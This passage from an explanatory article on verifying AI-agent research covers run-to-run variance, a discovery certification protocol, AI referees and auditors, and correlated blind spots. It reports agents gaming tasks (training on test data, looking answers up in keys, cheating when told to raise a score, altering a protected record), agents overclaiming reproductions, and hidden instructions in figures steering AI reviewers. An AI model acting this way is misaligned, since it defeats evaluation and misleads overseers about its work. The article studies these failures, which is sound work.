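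The winning solution used only about 2,400 training examples, which is striking for a model of that size, especially after the April method brought no measurable improvement to Claude Sonnet 4. But the agent in the new trial worked on the production model from the start, so its method never had to transfer from another model. The 65% is also the best of more than 50 scores on the audit that the agent was optimising for. The comparison with the released model covers only ten failures, while Anthropic's own training has to address many more.

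### The comparison with human researchers

The study also compared the agents with 28 people who had at least a year's experience in AI safety research. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures and could spend up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours with five agents working at once.

The agents received a score after every attempt, but the human researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. In its summary, Anthropic contrasts the 85% of the gap that the agents closed on deception with 20% for the human researchers, but the 85% is an average of the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is an average of all six human ideas. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the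 best human one. A fairer test would give both sides the same number of scored attempts and then compare their final methods on held-out data.

### Checks by outsiders

Anthropic ran and reported the whole study, with one co-author based at the University of California, Berkeley. Claude models also did the research, monitored it for cheating, and conducted and judged the Petri audits. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that AI systems with shared weights and training data may make more closely related errors than people do. An auditor from another developer would reduce this risk. The public benchmarks already provide some protection, since many were built elsewhere and some use fixed rules instead of an AI judge.

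As of early December 2026, nobody outside the project appears to have published a re-run, although Anthropic has released the code and benchmarks. The closest outside evidence is *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post about similar projects at Arcadia Impact. The agents in those projects sometimes cheated openly when told to raise a score, and researchers who read the long, jargon-filled logs often misunderstood what had happened.

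An outsider could start with the deception method, which needs only a small model and about half an hour on one GPU. Running it with several new seeds, two unused deception benchmarks and a non-Claude auditor would show how much of the 82% remains. These tests would not show whether the improvement lasts after later training on other tasks, which Chen and colleagues did not examine.

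## Running the agent again instead of its code

Most of the re-runs so far start from a program the agent has already finished. They show whether the program works again, but not whether the agent would find such a program again if given the same task. To learn that, a checker has to run the agent again from the beginning.

Suppose an agent attempts the spam task ten times. One of its filters really beats the old one by 4 points, and the other nine are no better than the old one. A company that wants a single good filter can use the best one, provided it also does well on held-out mail. But if the company plans to have the agent build a new filter for every customer, it should expect the agent to fail nine times out of ten.

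A single lucky run is sometimes enough. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used a language model to search for large cap sets, which are sets of points with no three in a line. They found one with 512 points in eight dimensions, more than anyone had found before. For some of their problems, they ran the search several times and reported the best result. This does not weaken the discovery, because anyone can check the 512 points directly.

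### How much identical runs differ

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) measured how much agents' results vary when the task stays the same. They gave each agent a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The agent could run 40 experiments to improve it, using 100,000 flights from 2005 for training and 100,000 from 2006 for testing. The researchers then scored the finished program on one million other 2006 flights hidden from the agent. The score was AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The starting program scored 0.715.

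An agent in these studies combines a language model with an agent program, such as Claude Code, that gives the model its tools.

| Study | Agent programs and models | Runs of each combination | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad comparison | Six programs, six models | 3, plus 8 runs on a seventh model | 116 |
| Repeated runs | Three programs, two models | 52 | 312 |
| Larger model | The same three programs, one larger model | 52 | 156 |

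In the second study, the average scores of the six combinations ranged from 0.736 to 0.746, a spread of 0.0095. Repeated runs of a single combination typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, which is larger than that spread. When the researchers retrained some of the finished programs from scratch, the scores changed by about 0.0002, so almost all of the variation between repeated runs came from agents writing different programs. Some of it may reflect changes at the companies hosting the models, which the researchers could not control.

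These figures exclude ten runs that broke the task's rules, for example by training on the labelled test flights. They included the seven highest-scoring runs in the study, so anyone who chose the top-scoring run without reading its code would have chosen an invalid one. Among the valid runs, choosing the best of three by score on the visible test flights raised the typical hidden score by 0.0081, so running the agent a few times is an easy way to get a better program.

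Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also tested the finished programs on a million flights from 2007. The average gain over the starting program was 0.0092, about a third of the 0.0280 gain on the 2006 flights, so most of the improvement was specific to 2006. Of the 446 programs that followed the rules, 33 did worse than the starting program on the 2007 flights, although none had done so on the 2006 flights.

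Some findings recur more reliably than others when an agent is run again. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li et al., 2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 four times on each of six benchmarks, with the task of improving published scientific models. On a set of Mars images, switching to a stronger standard image model gave an improvement of 44% to 48% in every run. On PFDelta, a benchmark about power flow in electricity grids, the four runs improved the score by 64%, 65%, 33% and 29%, because only the first two found a non-obvious way to reformulate the training objective. With two successes in four runs, the agent's true chance of finding this idea could be anywhere from 7% to 93%.

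### How many runs a fair comparison needs

With three runs of each combination, the weaker of two on the same model came out ahead in 28% to 44% of the possible comparisons. The earlier formula for the number of seeds also gives the number of runs needed. For a standard deviation of 0.0104 and a gap of 0.0067, with the constant rounded to 16, the result is 16 × (0.0104 ÷ 0.0067)², or about 39 runs of each agent.

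| Comparison | Observed gap | Runs of each |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 and the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0091 | 21 |
| Best and worst agent program on GLM-5.3 | 0.0067 | 39 |
| Best and worst agent program on GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0039 | 113 |

The researchers picked the widest gaps between agent programs after seeing the data, which tends to make the required numbers too low. Someone planning a comparison should use in the formula the smallest difference that would change their decision.

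Benchmarks with many tasks need fewer runs because each run averages over all the tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at a set of programming problems and found that an agent's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. According to Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs and a 1-point improvement about 36. But each run covers 500 problems, so 9 runs are 4,500 attempts.

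### The Discovery Certification Protocol

Even a repeatable result may owe little to the agent's experiments. An agent could run dozens of them and then submit a program that it could have written from the starting material alone. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, propose a test for this, the Discovery Certification Protocol. The researchers fix the task, model, budget and pass marks before the original run. The result then faces three gates:

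1. Does it beat the baseline by a useful margin on sealed data, which stay hidden until the agent has submitted its result?
2. Can fresh agents reach about the same score without the research? They get the same model, tools, budget and starting data, and any web pages that the original agent read. They do not get its history or any new measurements. They may use any valid method, and one success is enough to refute the claim.
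3. Does truthful feedback help more than neutral feedback? Pairs of fresh agents start from the same point. One agent in each pair receives the real results of its experiments, and the other receives replies that contain no measurements.

Passing the first two gates means passing the core test. The evidence test also requires passing the third gate, where truthful feedback must help by a margin fixed in advance. As a control, the researchers use problems with known answers to compare two neutral replies with different wording, which should make no difference.

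In one trial, a valid result failed the core test. The task was a knapsack problem, choosing the most valuable items that fit within given limits. The original agent scored 0.9349, but a fresh agent without its history or measurements found solutions scoring 0.9363 and 0.9356. The original solution was still a useful improvement on the baseline, but reaching its score did not require the original agent's experiments.

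### What zero successes can establish

If no fresh agent reaches the target, the success rate may be zero or merely low. Suppose each attempt independently has the same chance *p* of success. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which gets smaller as *p* grows. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance equals a chosen error rate α:

(1 − p)ⁿ = α

p = 1 − α^(1/n)

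With 96 attempts and an error rate of 1%, the bound is

1 − 0.01^(1/96) = 0.0468

If the true success rate were higher than 4.68%, 96 failures in a row would happen less than 1% of the time. The protocol requires this upper bound to be at most 5%, which takes at least 90 attempts.

Fresh agents might still be able to reach the result. If they succeed 1% of the time, there is a 38% chance that all 96 attempts fail. A success rate of 4% is also compatible with the bound, and at that rate 100 attempts would have a 98% chance of at least one success. The bound applies only to the tested model, budget and starting material, so a stronger model might reach the target on its first try. It also cannot show that the result is new to science.

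The same reasoning applies to n successes in a row, where the lower bound on the success rate is α^(1/n). Huang (2026), in *Autonomous disproofs of the Erdős unit distance conjecture with GPT-5.5 Pro*, ran a publicly available model eight times on the problem of how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An unreleased OpenAI model had recently disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture on this problem. All eight of Huang's runs produced a correct or essentially correct disproof, which puts the lower bound at about 69% with 95% confidence (α = 0.05).

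That rate depends on the information the model started with. Huang gave the model the theorem to prove and told it that mathematicians had accepted a proof. Mathematicians had largely believed the opposite for decades. The eight successes show that the model could reliably find a proof, but they don't show how often it would have disproved the conjecture without being told the answer.

### The Yacht and Ionosphere audits

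Ning and colleagues applied their protocol to two tasks with real data. The Yacht data describe ships' hulls and speeds, and the Ionosphere data are radar signals to classify. For each dataset, four on/off settings, such as whether to rescale the data, gave 16 ways to build a prediction model. The agent started with the results for two of the 16, could measure eight more and had to predict the other six. The researchers scored the completed table of results by how accurately it showed the effect of switching each setting, with 1 as a perfect score.

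| | Yacht | Ionosphere |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent's score | 0.768 | 0.655 |
| Score that counts as reaching the target | 0.718 | 0.605 |
| Best score without new measurements | 0.464 | 0.417 |
| Successes without new measurements | 0 of 96 | 0 of 96 |
| Successes with truthful feedback | 9 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Successes with neutral feedback | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Effect of truthful feedback (99% interval) | −8 to 57 points | 9 to 78 points |

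Both results passed the core test. They beat their baselines by the required margin, and none of the 96 fresh agents reached the target, which gives the bound of 4.68%. The fresh agents also passed all 45 control checks, although those checks tested only whether the agents could read and write files.

The official verdict on both results was "inconclusive". Neither passed the evidence test, which required the whole interval for the effect of feedback to lie above 30 points. In Yacht, one agent altered a protected record, which left the control comparison incomplete. In Ionosphere, the control comparison gave an interval of −9.5 to 12.9 points for the difference between the two neutral replies, slightly outside the permitted range of −10 to 10.

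Truthful feedback probably helped. In nine of the Yacht pairs only one agent succeeded, and each time it was the one with truthful feedback. If feedback made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 512. The protocol requires much stronger evidence. With 30 pairs, the agents with truthful feedback would have had to win at least 23 and lose none. An agent that succeeds only about half the time is unlikely to meet that standard without many more pairs.

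The nine successes also show that the original Yacht run went unusually well. Someone who repeated the project with real measurements could expect to reach the same level about 30% of the time (95% interval: 17% to 48%). The core test concerns only the level the original agent reached, not how often agents reach it.

The 96 failures are less impressive than they look because the scoring program automatically copied the original agent's eight measurements into its table, while the fresh agents had no such measurements. To see how much the measurements alone contributed, Ning and colleagues filled the six remaining entries with a simple average. This scored 0.426 on Ionosphere, higher than all 96 fresh agents, and 0.299 on Yacht. The original agent's own predictions added 0.229 on Ionosphere and 0.469 on Yacht. The core test therefore showed that the results depended on new measurements, but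 much of the Ionosphere result required no skill in interpreting them.

The researchers ran all the audits themselves and issued no formal certificate, which under their rules requires an independent authority to approve the plan and hold the sealed data. They report that two artificial tasks, one on speeding up a database and one on a simulated chemical process, passed both tests. In each task, agents succeeded 30 times out of 30 with truthful feedback and never with neutral feedback. The database task was inconclusive on the evidence test at first, but passed after the researchers corrected an error in the checking software.

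### New code for the same idea

A checker can also keep the agent's idea and have agents write new code for it. *The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested four ideas for improving a classifier, such as stopping its training early. On each of 18 tasks, agents wrote five programs per idea. The researchers chose the idea with the best average score and kept its highest-scoring program. They then compared that program with 12 new implementations of the same idea, using data that they had not used to make the choice.

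They did this with two kinds of agent, one with tight limits on its work and one with more freedom. With the limited agent, the chosen programs beat the baseline by an average of 0.48 percentage points, while new implementations of the same ideas beat it by 0.10. With the freer agent, the averages were 0.80 and 0.35. A few tasks caused most of the gap between the chosen programs and the new implementations, which was about 0.03 points or less on the typical task. A good score is therefore better evidence for reusing a program than for adopting the idea behind it.

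### Agents that repeat their mistakes

Agreement between runs does not make a result correct. In the study of simulated financial returns, Liu ran each agent three times on 20 of the samples that contained nothing to predict. The three commercial agents each reached the same verdict in all three runs on 70% to 85% of these samples. GPT-6.1 Terra, the agent with the 44% false-alarm rate, did so on 70%. Random verdicts with the same false-alarm rate would have agreed on only about 26%, so certain samples evidently misled it repeatedly.

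A model can even repeat the same wrong answer when it is run again. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested whether six models that process images could follow a winding path and list eight colours in order. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, although a great many sequences were possible.

A majority vote over repeated runs would remove only some of these errors. Liu estimates that differences between runs on the same data account for 26% to 46% of the variation in the commercial agents' verdicts. Most of the rest comes from differences between the samples, which a checker could detect only with new data.

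## AI systems as the ones who do the re-running

People cannot check generated research as fast as agents produce it. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes a project in which 67 teams checked 64 articles over two years. A project at the University of Zurich generated 1,000 economics papers between January and April 2026. The obvious answer is to have agents do the checking too. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers from a machine-learning conference. But agents also make mistakes when they check research, so someone has to measure how often.

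### 936 agents reviewing each other

*A Society of AI Scientists* (Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, November 2026) is the broadest trial so far of agents that check each other's research. Maier (2026) describes it in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, shared their code and data, and reviewed each other's work. Laboratory staff chose the topics and paid for the computing, but were not supposed to write code, debug or edit papers. Most experiments used open language models with at most 14 billion parameters, which kept them cheap enough to repeat.

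The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. Agents audited headline findings by recomputing them from those files and reproduced every claim they tested. This shows only that the papers matched their files.

In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal in which agents were the referees. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. The referees read only the text of each paper. When they had to stop because the account had run out of credit, the agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it had found a serious fault in each:

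- A program that was meant to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- A prompt gave the model the functions that it was supposed to discover.
- A script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

The editor warned the other agents. Less than two minutes later, one of them checked its own submission, found that the benchmark's answers had leaked into it and withdrew the paper. Re-running the code unchanged would have given the same 91.7% accuracy, but without the leak accuracy fell to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant.

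Suppose the benchmark had 48 yes-or-no questions, which would fit both percentages. The method then got 44 right with the leak and 31 without it. Guessing gets 24 right on average, so the gain over guessing fell from 20 questions to 7, a retained gain of 0.35. Guessing would miss 24 by 7 or more questions in either direction about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If so, the leak accounts for most of the original gain, but the method may still have a small real advantage.

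In 68% of 552 abstracts that reported null results, agents in the study mistook a non-significant result for proof that there was no effect.

### Reading compared with running

The journal also tested its text-only referees on 16 drafts with a known flaw and on corrected versions of the same drafts. The referees caught the flaw in 11 of the broken drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected ones. Only 11 of the 21 drafts that drew the objection were therefore broken, barely more than the half expected by chance. The editor said the referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". The corrected drafts openly stated the limitation, and the referees apparently objected to any mention of it.

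A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. For the spam filter, a referee might object that some test messages also appear in the training data. The script for that criticism would delete those messages and score both filters again.

| Referee's label | Criticisms run | Overturned the headline conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
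| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

The labels were somewhat useful, since major criticisms overturned the conclusion more than twice as often as minor ones. But half of the major criticisms made no difference to the headline conclusion, and a reader who followed up only the major ones would have missed 24 of the 101 criticisms that mattered. These 101 criticisms do not necessarily mean 101 false studies, because several may concern the same study. A script can also be wrong or test a condition outside the study's stated scope.

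Agents sometimes misread the results of a run. In one case, they plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which occur when a server refuses requests that arrive too quickly, as a "collapse" of an AI system's ability to improve itself. An altered re-run could easily lead to the same mistake, which is another reason to repeat the original condition at the same time.

The weakness of text-only review also affects the study's best-known finding. Two Gemini models rated 202 agent papers and 202 matching human preprints on a ten-point scale, and gave the agents' papers 2.01 points more for experimental rigour. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) therefore reported that the agents produced more rigorous research than humans. However, the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure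 for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. The two judges also saw only text, and all 21 text-only judging set-ups in the study failed a sanity check using text with scrambled words.

Authors can also manipulate an AI system that reads their paper. Torres (2026), in the newsletter issue *No. 036*, mentions cases of instructions hidden in published figures to steer AI reviewers. A script that recomputes a score from the data never processes those instructions.

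### Agents that try to reproduce published results

Running the code is a better check than reading the paper, if the agent can get the experiment to work. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. For each paper, it set one target result, a tolerance and a computing budget in advance. In one task, the agent had to reach the paper's 79.42% accuracy at classifying satellite images. Each of four agents attempted every paper once.

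| What the papers' authors had released | Best agent | Results reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained models | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% |
| Code and data | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27% |
| Data only | Muse Spark 1.2 | 15% |

The agents were poor judges of their own success. They claimed 128 reproductions, but a separate AI auditor confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43, and the auditor confirmed 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed too few, reporting 19 when the auditor confirmed 27.

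The auditor, Claude Sonnet 5, traced each number to the run that produced it and recomputed scores from saved outputs where necessary. Like the AI judge in *Into the Unknown*, it did not repeat the experiments. Three people graded the same runs without seeing the auditor's scores. Measured against their grades, the auditor's F1 score for identifying reproduced results was 0.82, where 1 means it missed no reproductions and wrongly confirmed none.

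In 63 of the 400 attempts, the agent wrote its own version of the method and never compared any part of it with the paper's numbers. In another nine, it reported a number that came with the released files. Neither kind of failure is evidence about whether the papers are right. In 76 attempts, the agent ran the experiment faithfully and still missed the target. Salunkhe and colleagues cannot tell whether the agent, chance or the paper caused these misses, because nobody reproduced the results by hand on the same computers.

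The agents cost $4,835 in total, or $66 per confirmed reproduction. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their price, so stronger agents may well do better. Success also depends on the task, since recomputing a regression from the original data is much easier than training a neural network on unfamiliar hardware. *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) describes an AI-assisted workflow that reproduced 87% of 92 studies, all of which used the same statistical technique. The failures came from incomplete replication materials.

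### Measuring the checkers

One way to test a checker is to give it some work with known errors and some without any. Its recall is the share of the known errors that it finds. Its false-alarm rate is the share of correct work that it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are right. A checker that flags everything has perfect recall, so recall means little without the false-alarm rate or precision.

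*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) presents CRED, a benchmark for AI systems that look for errors in studies of public policy. The first reasoning models, about 18 months earlier, had found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found about five in six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99%. The lowest cost of finding half of the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

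The 99% recall applies to papers with a single error of a kind listed in CRED's codebook. Recall fell when a paper had several errors, which is probably the normal case. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision on an older model, Codex 5.5, so the 99% has no matching precision figure. The checkers' confidence scores were too unreliable for deciding which papers a person could safely skip. They also used an AI verifier on the 1,000 generated economics papers from their own project. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes The Economist's report that none of these papers was free of errors and 842 had at least one severe error.

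False alarms can be very common. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had an auditor based on GPT-5.6 Terra read 81 defective and 150 correct pieces of scientific code, all written by Claude Haiku 4.5. The auditor read each program eight times without running it, and Dong counted a program as flagged if any reading found a serious fault. Each program was one step in a larger problem. Dong first presented the whole problem as the task, and the auditor sometimes faulted a program for not solving all of it. Dong then described the task as just the one step.

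| Task description | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Whole problem | 87.7% | 68.7% |
| Single step | 72.8% | 36.0% |

Suppose someone uses the second version on 1,000 programs, of which 100 are defective. It flags about 73 defective programs and 324 correct ones, so only 18% of its flags are right. Reading each program once instead of eight times lowers recall to 61.7% and the false alarm rate to 19.8%, which makes 26% of the flags right. These figures depend on the benchmark's labels, and some of the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions or accept faulty ones.

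In a second experiment, Dong gave small reports with planted faults to three kinds of checker. In 49 reports, the numbers did not match the results file or the log. In 25 others, the report, the results file and the log all contained the same wrong number.

- **A program that traced numbers to their sources** flagged all 49 inconsistent reports and none of the 25 consistent ones, since everything in those matched.
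- **The AI auditor** flagged 23 of the 25, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one case it calculated a value of 1 where the report gave 1000.
- **Running the code again** exposed the consistent errors directly, but it missed four planted faults in all because the correct values were close to zero and the comparison tolerated small differences.

The auditor's successes were on small programs whose results it could calculate by reading the code. It did badly when it had to compare many rows of data. In a third experiment, it missed all 20 tables in which Dong had duplicated some rows, although a few lines of code can find exact copies.

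The auditor also flagged 12 of the 74 reports meant to be correct. Dong read these objections and found that 8 identified real defects Dong had introduced by mistake while preparing the reports. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a similar problem. Its checks stopped 64 of 65 planted defects, but when eight models were compared as reviewers, they also rejected supposedly clean changes 113 times. Most of those rejections identified real weaknesses in the tests or code. Anyone who measures a checker therefore has to read its objections to apparently correct work before counting them as false alarms.

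### Shared blind spots

A second checker is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two checkers each miss 30% of errors independently, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of errors. If they miss exactly the same errors, the figure stays at 30%.

Several AI checkers together can find more errors than any one of them, but they can still all miss the same ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to a range of AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. More systems of the same kind might not have caught those. Combining reviewers can also add false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. On ordinary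 programming tasks, Dong's pool of 20 readings from three families of models found 48% of defects but also flagged 36% of correct programs.

About two thirds of the agents in *A Society of AI Scientists* ran on Claude models, and Maier reports that agents from the same model families shared blind spots. Torres summarises an account from a protein-design competition in which a separate reviewing agent helped but shared assumptions with the agents whose work it reviewed. In *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), two runs of Claude Opus 4.8 reached the same central result in economic theory from different starting points. The paper sensibly treats this as encouraging but not as two independent confirmations.

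Dong's system requires the auditor to come from a different company than the model that wrote the work. With the single-step description, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged about 26% of the defective programs written by the same model and 18% of the correct ones, so its verdicts were much less informative than those of GPT-5.6 Terra. These results are consistent with a benefit from using another company's model but don't establish one, because the two auditors also differ in ability. Running the code is a more independent check than adding another reader, because the result doesn't depend on a model's opinion. An agent still has to choose what to run, and an assumption it shares with the model that wrote the code can affect that choice.

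### What agents can now check in economics

AI systems can now re-run published research at large scale. The clearest example is economics, where leading journals have long required authors to release their data and code. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) applied an AI workflow to 4,452 data and code packages from five top journals. The workflow repeats the original calculations, compares them with the published numbers and then tests how sensitive the results are. For 3,460 of the packages (78%), it flagged discrepancies in the article or its appendices.

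The sensitivity test is a re-run with one unit, such as a person or a firm, removed from the data. Earlier researchers had demonstrated this test on nine articles. Schwartz and colleagues applied it to 1,908 articles and found that removing a single unit changed a reported estimate by more than 100% in 963 of them. A change that large would make an estimate of 2 negative or raise it above 4.

This does not mean that half of the articles are unreliable. Suppose a study estimates an effect of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.05 and finds no clear effect. Removing one firm might raise the estimate to 0.03, a 200% change, but the conclusion would be the same. If removing a firm instead moved an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 0.5 below zero, the study would have a serious problem. A checker therefore has to look at which estimate changed and whether the article's argument depends on it.

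The workflow also rewrote calculations in 496 articles so that they ran more than ten times faster with similar or better accuracy. This could be as useful as the discrepancies it found, because faster calculations allow many more re-runs under changed conditions in the same amount of time.

### Why a flagged discrepancy is not a refuted paper

The 3,460 articles include any with a flagged discrepancy, however small, even if it is in an appendix. Schwartz and colleagues say their workflow does not aim to evaluate articles, and they are still revising it as they learn from individual cases. The share of articles with serious errors is probably much lower than 78%. The Economist and the company Refine examined 100 papers accepted by top economics journals, using several AI models and a human reviewer who looked for serious errors. According to the passage Cowen quotes, they flagged 4,158 issues,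 about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error. Other issues included inconsistencies between a table and the text.

A discrepancy can also come from the checker's own choices. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), a language model reanalysed published studies. Its effect size estimate was within 0.05 standard deviations of the original in 24% of the studies and within 0.20 in 50%. An agent that excludes different participants or defines a variable differently can get another result even if neither analysis contains a mistake.

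Human teams face the same difficulty. Brodeur and colleagues report that the teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of the psychology articles when they started from the final dataset but only 28.4% when they started from the raw data, because they then had to work out how the original researchers had cleaned the data and chosen the sample. A failure to reproduce a result from raw data may reflect incomplete documentation rather than a false result.

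Checkers can also contradict each other. At the event Abid describes, independent teams reported conflicting results for 242 papers, so at least one team per paper had made a mistake or tested something different. Salunkhe and colleagues report that the organisers rechecked every claimed refutation.

Someone with thousands of flags can reduce them in stages. An agent first repeats the unchanged calculation in a fresh installation, which removes flags caused by a broken set-up. It then writes each remaining criticism as a script and measures how much the headline result changes. A person reads the scripts that overturn a headline result, checks that the change falls within the scope of the claim, and asks the authors about it before calling the paper wrong. The checker should also be given a mix that includes some papers with planted errors and some that people have carefully checked. Otherwise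 nobody knows how many errors it missed in the papers it did not flag.
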